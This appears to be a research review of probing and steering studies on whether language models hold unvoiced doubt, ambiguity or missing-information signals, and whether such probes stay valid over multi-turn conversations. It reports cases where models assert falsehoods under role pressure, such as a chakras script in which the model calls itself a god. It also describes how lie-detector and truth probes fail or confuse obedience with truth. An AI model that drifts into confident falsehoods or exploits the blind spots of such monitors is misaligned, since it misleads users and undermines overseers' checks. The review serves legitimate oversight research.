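A language model's hidden states often contain signs that a question is ambiguous or that an answer is likely to be wrong, and the model often answers without mentioning either. Researchers have changed hidden states, a method called steering, to make models hedge more, state lower confidence and decline more questions. The evidence about clarifying questions is much weaker, because the main steering experiment on ambiguous questions counted the model's clarifying questions together with its refusals.

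### Calling a question ambiguous, then answering it

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) compared how ten models answered 1,000 questions from AmbigQA with how they judged the same questions when a separate prompt asked whether each one was ambiguous. Of the 1,000 questions, 575 had more than one valid reading. These are the results for five of the models.

| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
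|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

GPT-4o called four fifths of the ambiguous questions ambiguous but asked for clarification on only one in 200 of them. However, it also called most of the clear questions ambiguous. A label is informative only if the model applies it more often to ambiguous questions than to clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B hardly did, so it recognized little ambiguity that it could have left unvoiced. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels are better evidence, because it called ambiguous questions ambiguous at a rate 24 points higher than clear ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification more often than any of the other nine models, but it did so slightly more often on clear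 questions than on ambiguous ones.

Su and Cardie also gave the models Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. The models then asked for clarification even less often. Haiku still had the highest rate on ambiguous questions, but it fell to 2.4%. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages signal to the models that the question has an answer. But the passages also helped nine of the ten models distinguish ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones. GPT-4o's difference between the two rose from 18 to 27 points, even though its rate of asking fell to zero.

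These models are now old, and the newest is GPT-4.1. Inferring hidden doubt from a separate judgment is also a problem, because the judging prompt listed signs of ambiguity, such as an unclear time period, and may have triggered a check that the models don't make when they are just answering. Finding out whether the doubt was present during the answer requires looking at hidden states.

### What a probe leaves open

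Even if a probe can detect from hidden states that "sort out the boiler" is vague, the model may not use that information, or may use it to pick the most likely reading instead of asking. A claim of unvoiced doubt therefore needs evidence that the signal can be decoded, that the model uses it, and that it affects whether the model asks or hedges.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, looked for the first two kinds of evidence for stated confidence. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question, the model's own answer, a line break and then a request to rate its confidence, for example as "almost certain". Steering the hidden state at the line break raised or lowered the rating, but steering at the next token had no effect.

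They also moved hidden states between questions. When they replaced the line-break state of a high-confidence answer with one from a low-confidence answer, the rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Gemma processes text in order, so at the line break it had not yet reached the request for a rating, but its hidden state already contained something that would determine the rating.

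A probe could read both the rating and the correctness of the answer from several places, including the token where steering had no effect. Decoding a signal at a token therefore doesn't show that the model uses it there.

The rating also reflected more than the probability of the answer's words. Six measures of word probability together explained 10% of the variation in ratings, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. The rating was only a fair guide to accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.71 for separating right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.75 for the average probability of the answer's words.

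### A few neurons that separate vague questions from clear ones

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, looked for a signal of ambiguity in hidden states. They paired vague questions with clearer versions, such as "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" and the same question about the NBA All-Star game. They averaged each question's layer 14 hidden states over all its tokens, then trained a linear probe on 400 questions of each kind to tell the two apart.

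The researchers call each number in the hidden state a neuron. They ranked the neurons by the size of their weights in the probe, added random noise to the top few, and kept the set where the noise lowered the probe's accuracy most.

This left one neuron in Mistral 7B, one in Gemma 7B and three in Llama 3.1 8B. The same neurons ranked highest on a second dataset, SituatedQA, whose vague questions leave out a time or place. Across both datasets, probes using only these neurons were right 89% to 97% of the time, nearly as often as probes using the whole hidden state.

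The selection method shows which neurons the probe depends on, which may differ from those the model depends on. The probe may also have learned something other than ambiguity. The clear questions were vague questions with details added, so they were usually longer, and averaging activations over tokens makes length easy to detect. Suppose one activation is 600 at the first token and near zero everywhere else. Its average is 60 over ten tokens and 40 over fifteen, which separates short questions from long ones regardless of meaning. Language models often have a few activations that are very large at the first token.

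In a further check, the small probes labelled between 88.7% and 98.5% of 1,000 ordinary trivia questions as clear. The probes could still be detecting length rather than clarity, since trivia questions tend to be long and detailed. Comparing vague and clear questions of equal length would be a better test.

To find out whether the neurons affect behaviour, Zhang, Duan and colleagues built a steering direction by comparing clear questions with ambiguous ones that a model had declined to answer directly. They then changed only the selected neurons along that direction and tested the model on 500 ambiguous AmbigQA questions that it had originally answered. The table shows how many it then declined.

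| Neurons changed | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one or three selected | 18.0% | 52.0% | 13.2% |
| The 100 with the largest weights | 38.4% | 58.2% | 28.8% |
| All | 68.8% | 62.8% | 53.6% |

Reversing the direction made Llama answer 56.2% of the questions it had originally declined, so three numbers can influence whether it answers. But the steering direction came partly from examples of declining, so it may have made the models more likely to decline any question, including clear ones. The results can't rule this out because the models were steered only on ambiguous questions.

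"Declining" here covers both asking for clarification and refusing, but none of the replies in the published examples contains a question to the user. The steered Gemma stops naming Iraq's prime minister and replies that it has no access to real-time information. Llama replies that it can't search for a YouTube video, and Mistral replies that the answer depends on context.

### Ambiguity in questions about company accounts

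In *FinInteract*, Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026) decoded ambiguity from newer models, using questions with two defensible answers. For example, Meta's 2023 operating income was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for the segment that includes its social apps.

They compared hidden states for each question alone with those for the same question plus a clarifying context. In four Qwen models, the difference was close to zero through most of the network and peaked in the last few layers. By contrast, Zhang, Duan and colleagues' probes reached nearly full accuracy before layer 5. The studies found signs of ambiguity at different depths, but they may not conflict, because they used different measures.

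In the two larger Qwen models, a probe also identified whether a question was unclear about which part of the company it referred to or about which accounting definition to use. The probe was right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for always guessing the more common type of ambiguity.

Wang and colleagues list four controls that are still missing:

- Adding neutral text instead of the clarifying context would show whether the first signal merely detects extra words.
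- A classifier that sees only the words of the question would show whether a phrase like "net income" gives the type away.
- Testing the probe on companies absent from its training would show whether it had learned which companies go with which type.
- Steering would show whether changing the signal changes behaviour.

The researchers interpret their results as showing that the models represent ambiguity but fail to act on it. The probe is a poor example of this, because it covered two types of ambiguity that the models do ask about. When the larger Qwen models asked questions, at least 85% of their questions mentioned the right type. No tested model asked about a third type, ambiguity over when a company counts revenue as earned, but the researchers had only nine examples of it and their probe didn't cover it.

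Agents in this benchmark could search, ask yes-or-no questions and answer, and failure to ask was not the main problem here either. GPT-5 asked for clarification on 98.8% of the questions but gave the intended answer to only 20.2%, compared with 95.4% when the researchers supplied the clarification and the relevant evidence. GPT-5 mini asked for clarification on 96% of these questions but on fewer than 1% of AmbigQA questions, where it could also ask. A low rate of asking in one setting therefore doesn't show that a model can't voice doubt.

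### The direction behind "I'm not sure"

A model can also have doubts about the facts. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, studied whether models put this doubt into words. They had Llama 3.1 70B rate how much uncertainty each answer expressed, then selected the questions with the most and least uncertain answers. At each layer they subtracted one average hidden state from the other:

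d = average h for uncertain answers − average h for certain answers

r = d / |d|

Here h is the hidden state at the last token of the question. Dividing d by its length gives a direction r of length 1, which they call the verbal uncertainty feature. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, and the states averaged (3, 5) before uncertain answers and (0, 1) before certain ones. The difference d is then (3, 4), its length is 5, and r is (0.6, 0.8).

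To test the feature, they used it for steering, with α setting the strength:

h ← h + α × r

Setting α to 2 adds (1.2, 1.6) to the two numbers in the example. In three models and on three sets of factual questions, answers expressed more uncertainty when α was positive and less when it was negative. A direction from one set of questions also worked on the other two. This is good evidence that the direction can control worded uncertainty, which here includes "I don't know" as well as "probably". However, the original answers rarely hedged without refusing, so the direction may have more to do with refusing than with hedging.

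To measure the doubt that a model might have voiced, Ji and colleagues used semantic entropy. They sampled several answers to a question, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated how spread out the groups were:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the groups, and p is each group's share of the answers. Suppose a model answers eight times when asked how long the landlord has to repair the boiler. Four answers mean 14 days (counting "two weeks" as 14 days), two mean 28 days, and two mean there is no fixed limit. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. If all eight meant 14 days, the entropy would be zero, even if the legal limit were 28 days.

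Semantic entropy can therefore miss consistent errors. It can also miss uncertainty about what the user means. A model that always takes "sort out" to mean a repair will give consistent answers even if it has no evidence that the tenant wanted one.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the uncertainty the model expressed in words and its semantic entropy ranged from 0.05 to 0.59. The table also shows confident errors (wrong answers that express little uncertainty) before and after steering.

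| Question set | Correlation | Refused before steering | Confident errors before | With a random direction | With the uncertainty feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.59 | 5.4% | 23.3% | 20.1% | 19.0% |
| NQ-Open | 0.38 | 9.1% | 40.2% | 35.2% | 26.2% |
| PopQA | 0.05 | 42.8% | 33.7% | 28.8% | 21.6% |

The correlation of 0.05 probably exaggerates the mismatch between Llama's worded uncertainty and its semantic entropy. If a model answers "I don't know" every time, its worded uncertainty is high but its semantic entropy is zero. Llama refused 42.8% of the PopQA questions, and these refusals may have lowered the correlation. But Mistral 7B refused only 15.4% of them and its correlation was still just 0.15, so refusals are unlikely to explain the whole mismatch. The larger Llama 3.1 70B matched its wording to its semantic entropy better, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.71.

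For the steering in the last column, Ji and colleagues set α for each question according to how far its semantic entropy exceeded its worded uncertainty. They steered the model only when a detector flagged a likely error. Across four models, this reduced confident errors by an average of 29.6% in relative terms.

Most of the improvement for Llama 3.1 8B came from answering fewer questions. Confident errors fell by 10.1 percentage points on average. A drop in wrong answers of any kind accounted for 6.7 points, and wrong answers that now carried more uncertainty accounted for the other 3.4. Refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%, and correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. The random direction also produced about three quarters of the reduction in confident errors on TriviaQA, 36% on NQ-Open and 40% on PopQA, so some of the effect came from disturbing the model in any direction.

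### Stated confidence and the chance of being right

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared a model's stated confidence with an internal signal of its accuracy. They had models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict, from the hidden state before the answer began, how often the model would be right. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's signal correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy. Another probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem.

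The two probes' weights pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. This is consistent with a model stating a confidence without using its internal signal of accuracy. The stated confidence and the accuracy signal could still be related, though, because probes with very different weights can give correlated outputs.

Miao and Ungar also calculated directions from differences between averages, much as Ji and colleagues did. The cosine similarity between the confidence and accuracy directions reached 0.26 when they asked only for a confidence rating, but fell as low as −0.63 when they asked for both a rating and a solution.

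They say the reasoning process disrupts the model's confidence. But the prompt they print asks for the rating before the solution, and they describe taking hidden states before the model had written anything, so the written reasoning is unlikely to be the cause. Preparing for a different task could still have changed the hidden states.

In their final experiment, Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each maths problem, then steered the model until its stated confidence was close to that target. Expected calibration error fell from 14.9 points to 3.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral 7B, and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. They describe this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, but the reductions in these figures range from 3.4-fold to 10.6-fold.

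The models' hidden states therefore held useful information that their stated confidence left out. This is evidence of an unvoiced signal, but it doesn't show that the models were using it, since the researchers supplied the link between the two. Gemma 3 27B's ratings may be closer to its accuracy because it is larger and was trained as an assistant.

### When low confidence leads a model to decline

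Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether confidence affects a model's decision to answer. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 four-option questions, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave each choice it made. It then saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. First-round confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did. At 77% confidence, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer.

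Researchers steered Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence to test whether confidence causes abstention. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. This is the most direct evidence that something like internal doubt can change a model's behaviour.

The steering direction came from comparing two sets of questions. In one set, there was a large gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the abstain option, and in the other the gap was small. The direction may therefore include a preference for the abstain option as well as doubt about the answer, which may explain part of the effect.

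The researchers also encouraged caution in the prompt, warning that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". In another experiment, the fifth option meant consulting an all-knowing model, and the researchers instructed models to choose it if their confidence was below a given threshold. With the wording used for GPT-4o, Gemma chose the option less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases, and 13 of them made Gemma choose it more than 80% of the time when the threshold was 100%. Rewording the instructions presumably didn't change Gemma's knowledge, so how often it chose the option depended heavily on the wording.

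A model may also fail to voice doubt because another signal has suppressed it. In 2025, Anthropic published two papers on tracing activity inside a model. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the researchers found that Claude declined unfamiliar questions by default, and that circuits for known entities could override this, sometimes wrongly. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, one of the two papers, gives the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. His name may be familiar enough to stop Claude from declining a question about him whose answer it doesn't know. If so, Claude is treating a familiar name as a known fact, and a probe for doubt might find nothing.

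### Does the signal lead to clarifying questions?

The internal studies support different parts of the claim that models have doubts they don't voice.

| Study | What researchers decoded | What changed when they steered |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Duan and colleagues | Vague or detailed questions | Clarifying and refusing, counted together |
| Wang and colleagues | Added context, and type of ambiguity | Not tested |
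| Ji and colleagues | Worded uncertainty | Hedging and refusing |
| Miao and Ungar | Accuracy and stated confidence | Stated confidence |
| Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues | Correctness and stated confidence | Stated confidence |
| Kumaran, Daw and colleagues | Confidence in an answer | Choosing to abstain |

Only the first two rows concern doubt about what the user means, which is the kind a clarifying question can settle. The others concern doubt about facts. A model might give a low rating to its claim about the landlord's deadline but have no signal that "sort out" is vague. All six studies used isolated questions or short exchanges, so they can't show whether the signals persist over many turns.

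A better test would start with a model that already asks at the right times, such as Qwen3.5-27B after the DialogGRPO training that rewarded useful questions. Researchers could look for a direction in its activations that separates vague requests from complete ones of the same length, then weaken that direction while the model runs. If the model stopped asking about vague requests but still answered complete ones normally, the direction would probably be part of what makes it ask. If it kept asking, it would not need that direction to do so.

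## Do internal measures keep their meaning as a conversation grows?

Internal measures don't reliably keep their meaning as a conversation grows. A direction in a model's hidden states that separates true answers from false ones in a new chat can give reversed results after a few turns, at least on the subject under discussion. Probes that detect missing information in single questions also do badly in conversations, where they usually indicate too early that the model has all the information it needs.

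Suppose a developer trains a probe on one-line requests to detect missing information, then runs it throughout the boiler conversation. The probe's score falls just after the tenant mentions the sister. The model may have inferred who is on the lease, or the probe may no longer measure what it measured in the first message.

### Fitting a direction for true answers

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They prepared yes-or-no questions about basic science and the model itself, with "Yes" and "No" correct equally often. They gave Gemma each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its hidden state as it processed that answer. They fitted a linear probe to predict from these hidden states whether the answer was true. Supplying both answers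 let them see how Gemma represented the one it would not have given.

The probe gives each answer a score φ, which is higher the more the answer looks true. To summarise a set of questions, they calculated a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer)]

If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 for the question "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, it subtracts 3 instead. A negative margin means the false answers outscore the true ones overall. Because the margin is a sum, a few large reversals can outweigh many questions that haven't changed.

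The first test was a short conversation in which the user says it is "opposite day" and the model deliberately gives two wrong answers, including that the Earth is larger than the sun. After these three turns, the margin for new science questions was negative. A direction for ethical answers reversed too, and Qwen3 14B showed similar reversals.

Gemma's answers had also reversed, with accuracy on general facts falling from 99.0% in a new chat to 11.8% on opposite day. The direction might therefore have tracked the answer Gemma was going to give, which is usually the true one. To separate truth from Gemma's likely answer, Lampinen and colleagues refitted the probe with opposite-day versions of the training questions included, still labelled by what was actually true. The new direction had to work whether or not Gemma's answers were true.

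### The subject of the conversation reverses, but general facts don't

They then used the improved probe on two longer conversations. One, from earlier research, was about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Gemma hadn't written either conversation, but the researchers replayed them as if the replies were Gemma's own and tested it with questions at different points.

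In both conversations, the margin for general facts stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the conversation's subject became negative. Gemma's accuracy followed a similar pattern.

| Questions about | New chat | After the consciousness script | After the chakras script |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
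| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | 0% |

The chakras result is clearer than the consciousness result. The consciousness questions include "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), and philosophers disagree about how to answer that for a language model.

The opposite-day control didn't prevent the reversals, and it doesn't fully explain them. On opposite day, Gemma is explicitly told to give false answers, whereas nothing in the chakras script labels the model's claims as false. The improved direction could therefore still follow whatever Gemma would assert on a subject, except when Gemma is told to say the opposite. Tran's probe, which also kept its first-turn weights, similarly followed the answer that one model maintained.

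These results make it harder to check a probe halfway through a conversation. Testing Gemma's probe on general facts after the chakras script would have suggested that it still worked, even though it had reversed on the subject that mattered. In the boiler conversation, the test questions would need to be about this tenant's lease rather than housing law in general.

### Is the model playing a role?

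Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations change to fit the role a model is playing. Several of their further tests support this.

When Gemma wrote its own replies to nearly the same questions about consciousness, the reversal was similar to the one from the replayed script. In a script where two copies of a model argue over whether they are conscious, the margin switched back and forth depending on whose turn it was. In the chakras conversation, adding a turn where the model criticises its earlier replies moved the on-topic margin partway back towards the truth. A lasting change in what Gemma had learned would be unlikely to reverse this quickly.

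Obvious fiction had much less effect than the conversations did. The margin hardly moved when Gemma's context included a requested story about a civilisation inside the sun, and it moved somewhat more with a story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name. The reversals also seem to depend on model size, since they were weaker in the 12B version of Gemma and nearly absent in the 4B version.

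Two studies of role-play complicate this account. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) told Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin. The model adopted the identity every time they tested it, but its internal truth scores changed little. The role still had some effect, because falsehoods the character would have believed scored higher than those the character would have rejected.

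von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, gave three models personas such as a flat-earther and placed both true and false answers after the same persona prompt. Many earlier probes failed at telling the answers apart. The researchers' own probe, whose training included questions with instructions to answer wrongly, never fell below an AUROC of 0.90 on any of the three models. One of them was Gemma 3 27B, the model in which Lampinen and colleagues found their reversals.

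A one-sentence role therefore doesn't necessarily reverse a well-trained probe. The reversals may occur only when a conversation builds up over several turns, or they may depend partly on how Lampinen and colleagues fitted their direction. Running von Klinski and colleagues' probe on the chakras script would help decide between these explanations. It would also test the probe on a multi-turn conversation, since they used only single-turn ones.

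They also found that earlier probes probably failed partly because they had learned to detect obedience, which usually goes with truth in their training data. In one test, the model was told to put its answer in square brackets, and the choice was between a right answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. With Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes mostly scored the wrong answer as more truthful. Confusing obedience with truth could be a particular problem in long conversations, because the user's instructions and preferences accumulate.

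A stable direction may still exist even when a probe's score reverses. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary facts, well below chance, but a probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on each.

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They used few conversations, and asking a test question may itself change the model's role. They read the hidden states after the answer was in place, so those states can't have caused it. They also don't know what mechanism produces the reversals. The conversations were unusually dramatic, too. In their Assistant Axis study, Lu and colleagues found that models stay close to their usual character when helping with coding and writing, so a conversation about a boiler may produce much smaller changes.

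### Steering can change direction too

To steer Gemma, Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction, using hidden states from just before Gemma answered. Adding this direction made Gemma answer "Yes" more often to questions about chakras in a new chat, but "No" more often after the full chakras conversation. Adding it had similar effects on answers to the consciousness questions before and after the conversation.

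The comparison was only between a new chat and a complete conversation, so we don't know at which turn the effect reversed. Still, a developer who finds a direction that makes a model ask more clarifying questions should test it late in conversations as well as on opening requests. Otherwise, the adjustment could make the model ask fewer questions when it has started to lose track of the user.

### Detecting when a conversation contains enough information

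Truth is only indirectly related to clarifying questions. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) looked for a more relevant signal, one that shows whether the model still lacks information it needs.

The first tests used single questions. The unanswerable ones were maths problems with a quantity missing, questions about a passage that didn't contain the answer, or questions with no known answer. Within each set, linear probes separated answerable from unanswerable questions very well, with average AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.98. Probes also transferred between the two maths sets (0.77 to 0.97) and between the two sets with passages (0.77 to 0.90).

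Wording could not explain the results for maths and passages, because a classifier that counted words, giving more weight to distinctive ones, scored 44 to 72 points lower than the probes. The results for questions with no known answer were less convincing, because the same classifier reached 0.94 on them. It is still unclear whether a model represents these questions differently from questions with missing details.

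To test the probes in conversation, the researchers built a benchmark of 423 conversations about maths, short computer programs and turning data into sentences. The user reveals one detail per turn. Each of the 1,661 user turns has a label showing whether the model has enough information yet. In 21% of the conversations, the user has supplied everything the model needs before the last turn, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting the last turn.

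Eight of the researchers checked the labels for the original 504 conversations and found that the lists of necessary details often included unnecessary ones. Another model shortened the lists under fixed rules, and the researchers dropped 81 conversations.

Probes trained on single questions failed on these conversations. In three of the four models tested, their AUROCs in the middle and later layers were between 0.20 and 0.55. An AUROC of 0.20 means the ranking is mostly backwards. Probes on the first one or two layers did better, at 0.77 to 0.85, partly because they picked up surface features of the text.

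The probes also indicated too early that the model had enough information, in 74% to 98% of conversations and by an average of 1.3 to 2.3 turns. That is a big error when each conversation has only three to five turns. A system relying on such a probe would stop asking questions while the user still had important details to give.

The model's own replies may be part of the problem. Removing them from the conversation raised the best AUROC for Granite 4.1 8B from 0.789 to 0.829. This fits the broader finding that a model's earlier replies can mislead it, although here they seem to mislead the probe.

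### A better probe that may only be reading the words

Training the probes on conversations raised their AUROC to between 0.925 and 0.935. But later turns in this benchmark are much more likely to be complete, and a score based only on how far through the conversation a turn came reached an AUROC of 0.934.

Kamiński and colleagues therefore compared turns at the same position in different conversations, such as the third turn of each. The table gives average AUROCs for these comparisons.

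| What the classifier uses | AUROC among turns with the same number |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.79–0.81 |
| Word counts from the user's messages | 0.79 |
| Number of details revealed, length of the text and type of task | 0.68 |
| Features of the conversation's design, including its total number of turns | 0.89 |

Every row except the last is a fair comparison for the probe. The last row uses the total number of turns, which nobody knows during a conversation. The probe beat a classifier given the text's length and the type of task, so it detected more than length. But it did no better than a count of the user's words, even though it had access to everything the model had computed.

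This doesn't prove that the probe relied only on the words. Two classifiers with the same AUROC can make different mistakes, so combining them might work better than using either alone. Kamiński and colleagues don't report results for such a combination. Their result shows that the hidden states contain information about what is missing, but it gives no evidence that using them improves on reading the transcript.

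### Letting a probe decide when to ask

Another experiment tested whether a probe could help a model ask questions at the right times. After each user message, the probe estimated the probability that information was still missing. If the estimate was at least 50%, the model received a prompt to ask one clarifying question. A simulated user then answered with the relevant detail, if any remained.

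In one conversation, Maria bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, gives away a quarter of them and sells the rest for $2 each. She sells 54 of the 72 muffins and raises $108. Qwen3.5-9B received the details as follows.

| Turn | New detail | Information still missing? | Probe's estimate | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 trays | Yes | 99.5% | Asked how many muffins were on each tray |
| 2 | 12 per tray | Yes | 79.3% | Asked for the price |
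| 3 | $2 each | Yes | 34.5% | Answered $144 |
| 4 | A quarter given away | No | 40.3% | Answered $108 |

The model moved from questions to assertions one turn too early, and the probe didn't prevent it. The probe estimated a higher chance of missing information on turn 4, when nothing was missing, than on turn 3. The model corrected its early answer when the last detail arrived, so the answer did no lasting harm.

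Across the four models, information was missing on 74% to 88% of the turns where the probe triggered a question (the probe's precision). For questions asked at random times, the figure was 54% to 58%. The next table gives the percentage of conversations that ended with a correct result.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 76.4% | 59.8% | 50.6% | 81.1% |
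| Prompt to ask when unsure | 75.9% | 81.1% | 45.9% | 76.6% |
| Recap before the final answer | 83.7% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 85.6% |
| Probe decides when to ask | 69.3% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| True labels decide when to ask | 72.1% | 68.1% | 66.0% | 86.1% |
| Random times, same number of questions | 51.0% | 53.7% | 30.0% | 58.4% |
| Keeps asking until the user has no details left | 82.0% | 71.9% | 75.4% | 91.5% |

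The probe was 14 to 28 points better than random timing, so timing matters. But it was reliably better than ordinary generation in only two of the four models, and worse in Qwen. It never beat a recap that repeated the user's messages before the final answer.

Better detection would not have helped much. Using the true labels to decide when to ask added at most 8 points, and Qwen still did worse than with ordinary generation. In 62% to 77% of the conversations using the probe, the model asked at least one question that none of the remaining details could answer. So some of the difficulty is choosing what to ask, and Kamiński and colleagues think much of the rest is using the reply.

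The probe changed how often models answered too early far more than how often they ended with the correct answer. Models answered too early in 92% to 99% of conversations with ordinary generation and in 23% to 69% with the probe. Yet conversations with a premature answer ended correctly about as often as those without one, differing by at most 4 percentage points in any model. Models usually revised their answers once they had the remaining details.

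This result is milder than the large differences Laban and colleagues found between early and late answers, though their stopping rule probably exaggerated those differences. But the newer conversations were short and the user always supplied all the information, so a model had a good chance to correct itself, which it won't have if a tenant sends the first draft to the landlord.

The method in the last row of the table, asking until the user had nothing left to say, worked better in every model than any other way of timing questions, even though some of the questions came after the model had enough information. The simulated user never got tired of answering, which probably favours this method. Still, the result suggests that a model can lose accuracy by stopping as soon as it has the minimum it needs.

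### Information that stays in the model but goes unused

A probe can also fail because it is applied at the wrong point in the conversation. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studied eight models that search databases for users, for example to find a restaurant. Just before a model acted, a probe could usually identify which kinds of detail the user had specified, such as a price range, but it could identify the exact value only 18% to 31% of the time. When the researchers probed the hidden states from three turns earlier, where the user had first mentioned the value, accuracy was 96% to 99%.

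When the user changed their mind, probes could still read both the old and new values at the points where each had appeared. Just before the action, probes identified the current value with close to chance accuracy (48% to 59%, where chance is 50%). But the largest models often chose correctly when the probe was wrong, so a poor probe result is weak evidence that the model has lost the information.

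Blocking the model's access to the earlier mention lowered its accuracy, so that information did affect its behaviour. Qwen-7B's omissions from searches also had different causes. In 230 of 687 omissions, there was little sign that the model registered that kind of detail as relevant. In another 197, it seemed to register the detail and favour the right value, but still left it out. The rest involved the wrong value or had no clear explanation.

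Similarly, a model that writes the tenant's letter without asking about the sister may not have registered that she matters, or may have registered it without acting on it. Only the first would be a failure to understand the tenant. Dokme and Heck didn't record how often the models asked questions or hedged, so their results can't show whether models ask more often in one case than in the other.

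### Few studies connect questions, hedges and hidden states

No study from 2026 appears to have recorded both hidden states and the rate of questions or hedges in the same conversations with users, though some have come close.

In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) had a model pause while solving a maths problem to ask a teacher questions. The teacher was usually another copy of the model. They used a probe on the model's hidden states from before and after it wrote each question to predict how often the final answer would be right. Using both states worked better than using either alone, so writing a question seems to change the hidden state in an informative way, even before the teacher answers.

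However, acting on those predictions was as likely to make a right answer wrong as to correct a wrong one. The number of questions is also weak evidence of the model's own habits, because the researchers' rule decided when it could ask. The same is true of the questions that Kamiński and colleagues' probe triggered.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) measured questions and uncertainty on the same turns, but did not use the models' hidden states. In its puzzle task, a person described a piece and a model had to pick it out. When asked separately, models gave less certain estimates for vaguer descriptions, yet they asked for clarification on only 3.5% to 16.7% of turns.

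They also tested whether hedges helped 210 people notice mistakes. People accepted 78% of wrong choices when they saw only the model's usual message, and 36% when they saw a precise description of the chosen piece, plus a hedge on selected wrong choices. But hedges based on the model's own stated uncertainty were poorly targeted and could do more harm than good.

*Believed but Not Said* (2026) compares what models wrote in group discussions with the answers they gave privately. On 57.8% of the turns where a model's private answer was false, its public message hedged on the false claim or ignored it. Someone reading only the discussion would therefore miss many of the errors. But the private answers are also text the model writes, and the study doesn't compare them with hidden states.

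### What a probe must add to the transcript

A probe is useful as a warning sign only if it predicts problems better than the visible conversation does. Researchers should first check it against turn position by comparing turns at the same position in different conversations. Otherwise, if most misunderstandings happen after turn 10, a probe that only detects long conversations will appear to predict them.

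The second comparison is with wording. Word counts alone matched the probe in Kamiński and colleagues' benchmark, and another language model reading the whole transcript would be a stronger test. A probe placed just before a model names an answer may also detect the name it is about to write, rather than a decision (*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, 2026). A probe placed just before a clarifying question might likewise detect only that a question is coming, which anyone could see a moment later.

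Answer length is another simple predictor of errors. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) notes that longer solutions and those written with low confidence are more often wrong. Once it also controlled for question difficulty, hidden states read early in the reasoning added little when it compared answers to different questions, though they could still help distinguish between two answers to the same question. For a conversation, this suggests comparing several continuations from the same point and checking whether the probe identifies the ones that go wrong.

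The fairest test combines these simple predictors first and then adds the probe. Suppose position, wording and length together predict, with an AUROC of 0.79, which replies the user will correct. If adding the probe raises the AUROC only to 0.80 on new conversations, the probe is hardly worth including. A rise to 0.88 would mean that the hidden states contain information the simpler measures missed.

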